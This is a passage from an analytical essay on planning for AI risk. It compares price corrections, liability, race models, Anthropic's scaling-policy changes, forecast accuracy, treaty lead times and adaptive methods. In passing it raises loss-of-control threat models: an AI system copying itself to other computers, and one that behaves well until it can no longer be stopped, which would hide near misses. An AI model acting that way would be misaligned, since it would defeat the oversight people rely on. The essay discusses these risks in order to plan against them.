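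Dreborg's list includes externalities because people who don't bear the harm they cause tend to cause too much of it, and a forecast of their behaviour projects that excess into the future. Officials who plan for the predicted amount of heating, traffic or AI are relying on decisions people made at prices that left out the harm.

But the landlord can fix this by putting a meter in every flat, without picturing the building in 2040. The couple will then close the window. Governments can do much the same with taxes on pollution, liability rules that make people pay for damage, and standards that forbid the worst practices. European emission standards made Dutch cars cleaner without anyone first designing the transport system of 2030. So an externality is a reason to correct a price, and it favours backcasting only if something blocks the correction.

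Meters won't help if a tenant stores petrol in the cellar. No payment can bring back people who die in a fire, and the tenant couldn't afford to replace the building. The landlord can still ban petrol, since a ban only takes authority and a way to check. But the landlord has no authority over the house next door, where a fire could start just as easily. Somebody would have to start from the wanted result, which is no fires, and work out what arrangement between the two houses would achieve it.

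Prices can also be part of a backcast. Geurs and van Wee list pricing policy among the measures a planner may find necessary after working out the scenario. They also report that Dutch fiscal measures in the 1990s were too limited to have much effect on traffic. The government could have charged drivers more but chose not to, and a detailed vision would have faced the same reluctance.

### A release worth 100

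Say a developer gains 100 from releasing an AI model, and the release has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 10,000, which falls on everyone. The developer bears 1% of that loss, so it expects

100 − 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 98

and releases the model. For society as a whole, including the developer, the expected result is

100 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −100

This leaves out any benefit to users. If they gained more than 100, the release would be worth the risk.

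A regulator can make the developer's expected result match society's by charging for the part of the expected loss that the developer ignores, which is 0.02 × 9,900, or 198. The developer then expects 98 − 198 = −100 and does not release the model. A charge of 99 would also have stopped this release, but it would not stop the release of a model worth 150 with the same risk, which would leave society worse off.

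The charge has to fall when the developer makes the model safer. Suppose tests costing 40 would cut the chance of disaster to 0.5%. The release would then be worth 100 − 40 − 50 = 10 to society, but the developer would pay for the tests only if the regulator lowered the charge to match the lower risk. Liability needs no such adjustment, because a developer who must pay for the whole loss afterwards has a reason to buy the tests even if no regulator knows about them.

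Liability can fail to deter a developer, however, if the damages would bankrupt it. A developer that owns 2,000 can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay at most 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 and goes ahead. Liability would deter it only if it owned more than 5,000. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the stock market valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion in November 2026. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Even one of the most valuable AI companies could not pay for a comparable pandemic.

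Charging the developer before release avoids this problem, but the size of the charge then depends on the regulator's estimate of 2%. If the true chance is 8%, the charge is a quarter of what it should be.

If the charge stops the domestic developer but a foreign company releases an equally dangerous model in its place, the world still faces an expected loss of 200. If the foreign company is less careful and its model has a 3% chance of causing the disaster, the charge has raised the risk. But if the foreign company would have released its model anyway, the charge still helps. Two independent releases would carry a risk of 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, and stopping one would reduce it to 2%. People who oppose regulation because of foreign rivals therefore need to show that those rivals would do more if domestic companies did less. Even then, the regulator could charge foreign companies for selling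 in the domestic market, though not for using their own models in their own countries.

### Making liability reach further

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts use smaller accidents to charge developers for disasters they could never pay for. If a developer's system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose there are ten such near misses for every disaster, so the release above has a 20% chance of causing a near miss. To raise the developer's expected payment by the missing 198, the court would add 198/0.2, or 990, to the damages after a near miss, which a company that owns 2,000 can afford.

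The proposal depends on near misses happening and becoming public. A system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped may produce no near misses, and large punitive damages give companies a reason to hide the ones that occur. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of disaster, the same number the regulator lacked.

Nuclear power is a precedent for sharing the cost of an accident. Congress limited the liability of American reactor operators in 1957 because private companies would not otherwise have built reactors. Since 1975, all operators have had to contribute if an accident at any one reactor costs more than its insurance covers. If AI developers did the same, five that own 2,000 each could together cover a loss of 10,000, and each would have a reason to care how carefully the others work. But the developer that caused the loss would still lose no more than 2,000,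 so victims would get more money without that developer becoming more cautious.

For liability to deter developers, they also have to believe in the danger. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% expects to pay only 10, even with full liability and unlimited funds. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that corrective taxes can't reach the best outcome when people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial in a sandbox (limited use under supervision) and use the results to approve or withdraw the system. This is a forward adaptive method because it requires no picture of the future. But people must be able to end the trial safely, which is more plausible for a medical chatbot than for a system that might copy itself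 to other computers.

### Developers who would suffer too

A factory can pollute a distant river without suffering the harm itself, but a large enough AI disaster would ruin the developers who caused it too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that competition can still make them reckless.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability lies between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. They value another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity, so with an enmity of 1 they consider another team's success as bad as a disaster.

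Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. It stops cutting safety when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals this cost, so

*s* = μ/(*en*)

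or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams would raise that chance to 80%. If there were two teams but their enmity was only 0.5, they would take every precaution.

In this model, the two hostile teams also choose full safety if we fine whoever causes a disaster an amount equal to the value of winning. But the team at fault must survive the disaster to pay the fine, and someone must survive to collect it.

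Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can increase the danger. In the example with two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Regulators therefore can't assume that either secrecy or openness will make a race safer.

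In these models, precautions slow a team down, which is not always true in practice, since customers may prefer a more reliable system. There is some evidence that people behave as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race responded to their opponent's previous choices, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Real developers may be more careful because, unlike the participants, they have a company to lose.

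*Against racing to AGI* disputes that states are in this position. It argues that supporters of racing, who think each side does best by racing whatever the other side does, overestimate the prize and overlook that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If that is right, governments already have a selfish reason to slow down, and persuading them of it could replace some of the charges that no authority can impose.

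### How large the charge should be

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) calculated the right tax for a government that can charge everyone. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will prove disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then can't switch back, and suffer damage worth one to five times their output. If 20 years pass without a disaster, people lower their estimate of the risk from 20% to about 8%.

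Society does best by adopting the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement is a reason to wait because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when growth is fast. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

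Firms adopt too fast because they count only the part of the damage that they suffer themselves. To correct this, the government taxes each sector's use of the technology by

τ = *p*λη(δ − γ)*Q*/(ρ − *g*)

where *p* is the chance that the technology is disastrous, λ the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, η the chance that the sector can't switch back, δ the damage to society, γ the damage to the firm, *Q* the quality of the technology, ρ the interest rate and *g* the technology's rate of improvement. In the most dangerous sector of the example, society would lose five times the sector's output and the firm about 2.24 times. With *Q* = 1, the tax at the start is

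0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2.76/(0.04 − 0.026) ≈ 0.99

or 99% of the sector's output. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the tax is nearly seven times the output, which amounts to a ban. A regulator who is wrong about growth by little more than one percentage point would therefore set a completely different tax.

A single tax for all sectors can't change the order in which firms adopt the technology, and that order may be wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They show that a sandbox, in which less dangerous sectors use the technology freely while the others wait until a set date, can do better than leaving firms alone. Neither the tax nor the sandbox requires a vision of society in 2060.

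The model suits misuse better than loss of control. It assumes that a disaster is just as likely however many sectors use the technology, so caution reduces the damage but doesn't prevent the disaster. With loss of control, the main reason to wait would be to keep a dangerous system from being built. The model also assumes a single government and an economy that survives the disaster.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones instead considers AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. According to Acemoglu and Lensman's summary, whether to use it depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much they can benefit from consumption.

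Two governments could agree on every fact about AI and still set very different charges, because extinction has no market price. For example, suppose a year of life today is worth 6, extinction is worth 0, and AI would make people 50 times richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a year of life becomes worth 6 + ln 50, or about 9.9, and people should accept an extinction risk of up to 39%. If well-being instead follows the formula 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption compared with today, it can never exceed 7. A year of life then becomes worth 6.98, and people should accept a risk of at most 14%.

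### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that pledge in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the same problem as with a rival abroad, though here the rivals may be in the same city. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

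Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post that announced the new version. It could not tell whether models had crossed some of its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. Governments had meanwhile shifted their focus towards competitiveness, and one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that the highest standard of security for model weights was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

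Competition explains only part of this. A regulator who wanted to charge for biological risk would have struggled with the same ambiguous tests. The company also had a commercial interest in dropping the promise, so its explanation is not independent evidence that the promise was unworkable. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

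Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding and reports on risk every three to six months. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances. For example, it will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Armstrong and colleagues predicted much the same for a race in which all teams know each other's capabilities. In their model, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, so it takes fewer precautions as the others catch up.

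Yet Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November 2026 without waiting for its rivals. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up about half its lead. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A share price can move for many reasons, but investors evidently don't always punish caution.

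A good reputation gives a cautious company some of the benefit of its caution. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He claims that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The reputational benefit may well make up for a six-week delay, but a company that stopped for five years would probably attract few recruits.

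### Where a charge would work for AI

Loss of control meets Dreborg's condition, and the usual corrections are unavailable. AI models have already breached other companies during testing, and courts can deal with damage on that scale. If people permanently lost control of a system, there might be no court to hear a claim, and no company could pay for the damage. Standards that apply before training wouldn't depend on anyone paying afterwards, but they would have to cover every developer able to build such a system. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most could not train a frontier model, so an authority might start by covering far fewer, but planners would still have to work out how to create that authority.

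Correcting the price is much more promising for cyber misuse. Attacks are frequent, so insurers can estimate their cost, and most of the damage is small enough for a software company or its insurer to pay. A government could make software companies liable for weaknesses they knew about and didn't fix. Criminals abroad would still pay nothing, but hospitals would have better software.

Biological misuse is closer to loss of control, because the damage could exceed any developer's assets and deaths are irreversible. Anthropic sets one of its thresholds at models that could help skilled teams make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. A government can still use fines to enforce safeguards and the screening of DNA orders within its own country, so the condition favours backcasting only for reaching developers and suppliers in countries without such rules.

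A charge for unlawfully seizing power is useless against a group that uses AI to take over a government, because the group would then control whoever collects the charge. Safeguards therefore have to work beforehand. One such safeguard is to limit what insiders can do, and Anthropic recommends that these limits cover even the chief executive. Taxes can still work when power is concentrated lawfully, as long as the tax office functions. If one company earned a tenth of the world's income, governments could tax its profits and share out the money without agreeing on what society should look like in 2050. They would have to do this while the company still needed their permission to operate.

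## Fifth test: is there enough time and influence to take another path?

Taxing or breaking up a company takes years. Other measures against AI risk also take time, and someone must have the influence to carry them out.

Futures researchers have two separate reasons for backcasting when the horizon is long, and KTH's lecture slides include both. Forecasts based on models of society become less accurate over long periods and when trends break. Large changes to society also take decades, so planners need a date distant enough to allow for them. The couple saving for a flat face both problems. They can't predict what flats will cost in ten years, and even if they could, they couldn't save 60,000 euros by next spring.

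With AI, the first reason may apply without the second. If the technology changes fast enough, nobody can predict even three years ahead, but three years is still too short to rebuild much of society.

### How accuracy falls with distance

People who argue about long-range forecasts mostly pick a few that came true or a few that failed, according to *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. A proper experiment takes ten years or more. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) avoided the wait in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* by using forecasts of up to 25 years that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997.

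Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region would secede. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

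Specialists in nuclear weapons had an average error of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for everyone else. On borders, the specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092). The average error grew by about 0.002 for every extra year on the nuclear questions and by 0.005 on borders. Nine of the 40 border changes had happened by 25 years, so someone who knew only that total and gave each change a 22.5% chance would have scored 0.225 × 0.775, or about 0.17. The forecasters scored slightly better, about 0.15, without knowing the total.

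These figures probably overstate how much skill the forecasters lost. Few borders change in five years, so anyone who gives every border change a low probability scores well over that period, and worse over 25 years, when more borders change. But Tetlock and colleagues also warn that they had few forecasters and had chosen slow-moving subjects, in a calm period of history, to give the forecasters a fair chance. AI changes faster than those subjects, so forecasts of it may well deteriorate faster.

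Their results on nuclear war are more worrying for anyone who plans for catastrophes. In 1997, the specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). A good record in quiet years is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster would see a disaster coming.

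Planners can't count on forecasters to settle their differences about AI either. The specialists and superforecasters who gave such different odds of extinction in the 2022 tournament discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

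All this is a good reason to distrust long-range forecasts but a weaker reason to backcast, because the path in a backcast also depends on predictions that become less reliable the further ahead they go. Backcasters avoid only having to say which future is most likely. The stronger argument for a long horizon is that many things can't change quickly.

### What takes decades and what doesn't

Renewing a country's vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft takes 15 to 30 years, but Geurs and van Wee give shorter times for some other measures. They assumed that an average policy takes about five years to prepare. Regulations may then take one to five years to implement, while changes to land use and infrastructure need about 15 to 20 years to have their full effect.

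They also expected that with more time, people could rely more on technology and would have to change their habits less. A short horizon therefore rules out the slow measures and makes the remaining ones harsher, which is one reason people who expect dangerous AI soon so often propose a halt.

Backcasters are used to having more time than this. Kishita and colleagues call a project short-term if it covers 10 to 20 years, mid-term if 20 to 30, and long-term beyond that. KTH's slides give 40 to 50 years as typical, and suggest concentrating on roads, buildings and other things that will still exist at the end of that period. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, mentions decisions on urban layout, the tax system and the power grid, which planners have to make soon to keep distant goals achievable.

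Distant dates also have a political advantage. The Cynefin Co notes that people agree more easily when they look beyond the short term, especially if changing a policy would be politically damaging. A minister can endorse a target for 2050 without closing any airports this year, but the agreement is worth less because a later minister will have to close them.

Little in AI lasts as long as a motorway. Companies replace their models within months and most of their chips within several years. Laws, treaties and inspectorates would have to keep up, but they change more slowly.

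### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasters give very different dates, partly because they are forecasting different things. In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first "general" one in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a conversation test, do well in a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. A general system has to pass harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car.

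A survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026 defined AGI much more strictly, as AI that does better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Since half of 80% is 40%, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2050.

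At the other extreme, *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has the leading company automating its programming early in 2027. Some of its authors expected this to take longer.

None of these definitions is about danger. A system that can't assemble a model car might escape its operators' control, and one that outperforms every lawyer might be perfectly obedient. Even so, the dates are the best available guide to how much time planners have. From December 2026, it is one year and eight months to August 2028, five years and ten months to October 2032, and about 23 years to the beginning of 2050.

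### Which measures fit which date

Past laws and treaties give an idea of how much governments can do in that time.

| Measure | Start and end | Time taken | End if started in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US competition case against Google over search | lawsuit, 2020, to ruling on remedies, 2025 | almost 5 years | late 2031 |
| Partial nuclear test ban | first talks, 1958, to entry into force, 1963 | almost 5 years | late 2031 |
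| EU AI Act | proposal, April 2021, to enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5 years 4 months | April 2032 |
| Ban on landmines | start of the campaign, 1992, to entry into force, 1999 | 6 years 5 months | May 2033 |
| Protection of the ozone layer | first convention, 1985, to the end of CFC production in rich countries, 1996 | almost 11 years | autumn 2037 |
| Chemical weapons ban | working group, 1980, to entry into force, 1997 | about 17 years | around the end of 2043 |

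Nothing in the table would be ready by August 2028. Before then, people can mainly take steps they already have the authority to take. A company can delay a model, as Anthropic did for six weeks, or let in outside evaluators. A government can use existing laws, for example by refusing to buy AI systems that its staff can't switch off.

Diplomats can sometimes be quick too. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text of the test ban in less than two weeks, and the treaty was in force by October. But they had almost five years of talks behind them, and they left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. A narrow AI agreement by 2028 is conceivable if it covers only what each country can check from outside. But a training run in an ordinary-looking data centre, like an underground test, would be hard to check without inspections.

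A law that took as long as the AI Act would be ready six months before October 2032. That leaves little time, because developers would have done most of the work on the new system before anyone could enforce the law. But parts of a law can take effect earlier. The AI Act's first prohibitions applied from February 2025, less than four years after the proposal. Legislators added the Act's rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

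If the date is 2050, there is time for every measure in the table, and governments could even fail once and try again. But they couldn't delay for long, because work on a treaty that takes as long as the ban on chemical weapons did would have to begin by about 2033.

Nobody knows which date is right, so a planner has to weigh them. Metaculus users in effect gave an even chance that general AI would come after October 2032, so by their estimate a law that is ready in April 2032 has a slightly better than even chance of being in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied a chance of about 60% that AGI won't exist by 2050. On that estimate, even a treaty that takes 17 years would probably be ready before AGI. The possibility of AI in 2028 is therefore a reason to take fast measures now, but it doesn't justify giving up on slow ones.

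### Gaining time

AI planners can try to delay the date they are planning for, whereas the Dutch transport planners had to work with 2030. If governments agreed to the ten-year halt proposed by the researchers Fithian and Holliday, a system that would have arrived in 2032 might arrive in 2042. That would leave enough time for an agreement as slow as the one on the ozone layer.

However, an international halt also takes time to negotiate. A company can stop this week, but that gains little time unless its rivals stop too. A plan therefore has to start with an agreement that delays dangerous systems, and the agreement has to be simple enough for countries to conclude in a year or two, even if it leaves most questions for later.

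Lead times can also become much shorter in an emergency. Vaccines normally take many years to develop, but scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020 and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. Researchers already had much of the technology, and governments paid companies to start production before the trials ended, although it usually starts afterwards.

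Geurs and van Wee thought their plan could happen in time only if public awareness changed radically, for example because of droughts, floods or food shortages. A serious AI accident might change awareness this much, as long as it left people able to respond. Officials would respond faster if they had drafted the law and chosen the inspectors beforehand, so preparing slow measures is useful even if nobody will vote for them yet.

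### Working back from a near deadline

One might object that a long horizon isn't necessary, because people often work back from short deadlines. Caterers do it for a wedding next Saturday. If our couple's landlord wants them out in three months, they will work out when to sign a new lease, when to start viewing flats, and which documents they need this week.

That is correct, and it supports Holmberg and Robèrt, who left a long time horizon off their list. Counting back is useful over any period because it shows which options are no longer available. A law that took as long as the AI Act would have had to be started by April 2023 to be ready by August 2028. An official who wants protection by then can stop drafting a new law for that purpose and look at what existing laws allow.

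But the couple can only choose between the flats on the market that month. They can't save a deposit, retrain for better jobs or persuade the city to build more housing. Over a short period, few of the trend-breaking solutions that Dreborg hoped for are feasible. Someone who plans for 2028 still benefits from working backwards, but mostly by getting a good timetable for measures they already knew about.

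### Who would carry out the plan

A plan can allow enough time and still fail because nobody in it has the power to act. In a 2011 critique, the Swedish researcher Josefin Wangel found that backcasting studies concentrated on what should change, usually in technical terms, and paid much less attention to how it would change and who would change it.

Geurs and van Wee's study shows how easily this happens. They assumed that other OECD countries, and the rest of the Dutch economy, would make the same cuts as Dutch transport. This was a reasonable way to keep the study manageable, but persuading those countries might have been harder than anything in the transport plan. Some later methods address this question in a separate step. According to Kishita and colleagues, Quist's version of backcasting includes an analysis of what has to happen, how, and who has to do it.

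Planners can make a rough check of a plan by stating who must carry out each step. For example, the difficulty of "A register of data centres exists by 2030" is easier to see when planners rewrite it as "The American and Chinese governments each order their companies to report every large data centre, and let the other side check".

Influence also affects which method to use. KTH's slides recommend explorative scenarios to someone who can't affect which future comes about and wants a strategy that works in several. So two organisations with the same worry may need different methods. A national government might backcast from a limit on AI, while a small software company might prepare for futures with and without the limit.

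The governments of the United States and China have the most influence because most of the leading developers are in those countries. Other governments have less, but some still have a fair amount. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and in 2019 the Dutch government kept one from reaching a Chinese customer by not renewing an export licence. The European Union can set conditions for anyone who wants to sell in its market, but it can't stop a company from using a model in the company's own laboratory in California.

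An AI developer decides when to train a model, who may inspect it and how well to protect its weights. It can act within days, faster than parliaments usually can. But it can't bind its rivals, and it loses most of its influence if it falls far behind them. A path that depends on a cautious company staying cautious for twenty years is therefore much riskier than one that depends on it giving evaluators access next month.

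A small organisation can rarely take the main steps itself, but it can sometimes get others to take them. Six groups started the campaign against landmines in 1992. They found sympathetic governments, above all Canada's, and a treaty was in force less than seven years later. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A landmine ban can still save many lives without them, but an AI agreement that neither the United States nor China joined would not cover most of the developers it is meant for.

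Suppose a small organisation can work on either an international treaty that would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe or a better shutdown test that would reduce the risk by 1%. Its work would raise the chance of the treaty by 0.1 percentage points, or the chance that companies adopt the test by ten points. On average, working on the treaty would remove 0.05% of the risk (0.001 × 0.5), and working on the test would remove twice as much, 0.1% (0.1 × 0.01). If the organisation could raise the chance of the treaty by 0.3 points instead, the treaty would be the better choice. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how planners who ask only what would solve the problem can easily overlook how much difference they themselves would make.

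### Time and influence for each AI problem

For loss of control, the result depends most on when dangerous systems arrive. If they arrive around 2028, there is no time to set up a new inspectorate with powers in every country, and planners can work back only to steps by companies, orders under existing laws and perhaps a narrow agreement that gains time. If they arrive around 2032, national laws and a simple treaty are possible if governments start now. If they arrive around 2050, planners have as much time as backcasters usually have. In all three cases, the plan depends on two governments and a handful of companies, so anyone else making such a plan needs a credible way to influence them.

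Planning against the use of AI in cyberattacks doesn't require choosing a distant date. Attackers and defenders already use AI, and a hospital can patch its software this week without anyone's permission. Legislators could pass a liability rule for known vulnerabilities within a few years. There is enough time, and many people can act, but they can do so within the present system, so the time horizon gives no particular reason to backcast.

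In biological misuse, some of the equipment is much more like a vehicle fleet. Laboratories can buy desktop machines that make DNA, and one sold today without built-in screening could still be running in ten years. A standard for new machines is therefore urgent even if the danger is still some way off, and backcasters are good at finding decisions like this. Governments can set such a standard at home fairly quickly, but a rule that binds every country could take six to seventeen years, judging by the treaties on landmines and chemical weapons.

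To prevent an unlawful seizure of power, planners have to act before AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse to take part. Armies and ministries buy equipment slowly, so this replacement will probably come after the first general AI system is built, and there may be time to write safeguards into the purchase contracts. Influence is the greater obstacle, because the safeguards would restrain the same leaders who have to sign the contracts. Those leaders are most likely to agree when they expect to lose office one day and don't want their successors to have unlimited power.

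If an AI company concentrates power lawfully, governments have less time to act than the forecasts suggest. The antitrust case against Google took almost five years, and the judge then declined to order the company to sell its browser. A government that waits to go to court until an AI company earns a tenth of the world's income would face a far richer opponent than Google, and might depend on that company's systems to prepare its case.

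## Sixth test: is change too fast for a planned path to hold?

Even if a government sues an AI company promptly and wins, the products covered by the ruling may no longer be in use. Suppose each year there is a 20% chance that something essential to a plan stops being true. The chance that the plan holds for five years is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and for fifteen years it is about 4%. Planners who decide only what to do this year run the same 20% risk, but if they are wrong they lose a year's work and can start again from the new facts.

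### The case for small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic argument for planning this way in *The science of "muddling" through* (1959). He imagines an official setting policy on inflation. In theory, the official would rank everything people value, such as full employment and the safety of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, including abolishing prices and markets. The official could instead aim for level prices, keep a few other goals in mind and ignore the rest.

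Lindblom thinks officials avoid lasting mistakes if they change policy in small steps. They have usually taken similar steps before, so they know roughly what will happen. They don't have to predict the effects of a big jump, because no single step has to solve the problem. As they take each step, they can test their prediction about the last one, and they can often correct an error quickly. They can even manage without a theory. Nobody fully understands why teenagers commit crimes, but officials can choose between two juvenile court procedures by looking at what happened after similar changes.

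That is attractive for AI because there is no agreed theory of how disaster would happen. Change through small steps need not be slow, either. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a summary for transport planners, includes the claim that frequent small steps can be the fastest route to change.

Dave Snowden, a consultant on complex systems, criticises backcasting more directly. In Cognitive Edge's *Casting around*, he groups it with methods that define a future and then try to close the gap between it and the present. He would rather describe the present accurately, find out what people can change, and experiment. People can start with a general sense of direction and may end up somewhere better than they intended. In his commentary for The Cynefin Co, he adds that backcasting and forecasting make the same assumption about causality. Both need someone to say in advance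 which action will produce which result. If a government pays for AI safety research, for example, companies may spend less of their own money on it, so the next step in the plan starts from a situation the planner did not expect.

In the *Transcript of Episode 11* of The Jim Rutt Show, Snowden says that in human systems one can map pathways from the present but can't define an outcome. If he means that nobody can guarantee an outcome, a backcaster can agree. People can still want a particular outcome, and in *As through a glass darkly*, Snowden (2024) describes changing a system so that a desired outcome becomes easier to achieve. He also sells the methods he recommends, and like Dreborg, he argues from the nature of the problems rather than from a comparison of results.

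### Testing many plans against many futures

These arguments are strongest under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. Before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, most forecasters overlooked cheap airlines and price cuts by the ferry companies. Twenty years later, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than those forecasters had predicted.

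Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on predictions can be dangerous in a fast-changing world. In robust decision making, planners use computers to look for weaknesses in their plans:

1. They list the plans they are considering, the facts they are unsure of and the results they care about.
2. A computer model calculates how each plan would do in each of a large number of futures, which differ in those uncertain facts. Nobody has to say how likely each future is.
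3. The planners look at the futures in which a plan fails and work out what these have in common.
4. They change the plan to cope with those futures and run the test again.
5. They compare the plans that remain and decide which weaknesses they can accept.

Suppose a health ministry wants to protect hospitals against cyber attacks. The table gives invented costs, in millions of euros, for three plans in each of three futures, including the damage from attacks. A plan's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan for that future.

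| Plan | Attacks grow slowly | Attacks grow fast | Attackers get past most repairs | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster software repairs | 10 | 60 | 200 | 130 |
| Backup systems everywhere | 40 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Faster repairs, with backup systems ready to install | 20 | 55 | 80 | 10 |

The third plan is never the cheapest, but it costs at most 10 million more than the cheapest. A ministry that had forecast slow growth would have chosen the first plan and risked losing 130 million.

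The ministry can build its model from records of past attacks. There are no such records for loss of control, so a model of it would be based on the analysts' guesses. Extreme futures are another problem. If the table had a column in which everyone dies unless the ministry picks one particular plan, a planner who looked only at the largest regret would pick that plan almost regardless of its drawbacks, however far-fetched the column was. To leave the column out, the planner would have to judge how likely that future is, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

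### Acting, watching and switching

Researchers in the Netherlands developed adaptive pathways, the other main method, for water management. New national climate scenarios in 2006 had forced planners to update plans based on the old scenarios, and the government wanted an approach that depended less on any particular scenario. Planners now begin by asking under what conditions a measure will stop working, which they can often answer without knowing when those conditions will arise.

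Suppose a town's dike is high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a storm barrier takes 20 years to plan and build. The town has to decide on the barrier when the rise reaches 30 centimetres if the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, or 10 centimetres if it is rising by two. Until then, it can maintain the dike, keep the land for the barrier free, and measure the sea. It may find by then that moving some houses would be cheaper.

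*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) calls the latest moment for a decision a decision node. Planners find it by working back from the point at which the current measure fails, so even this forward method involves some backward reasoning.

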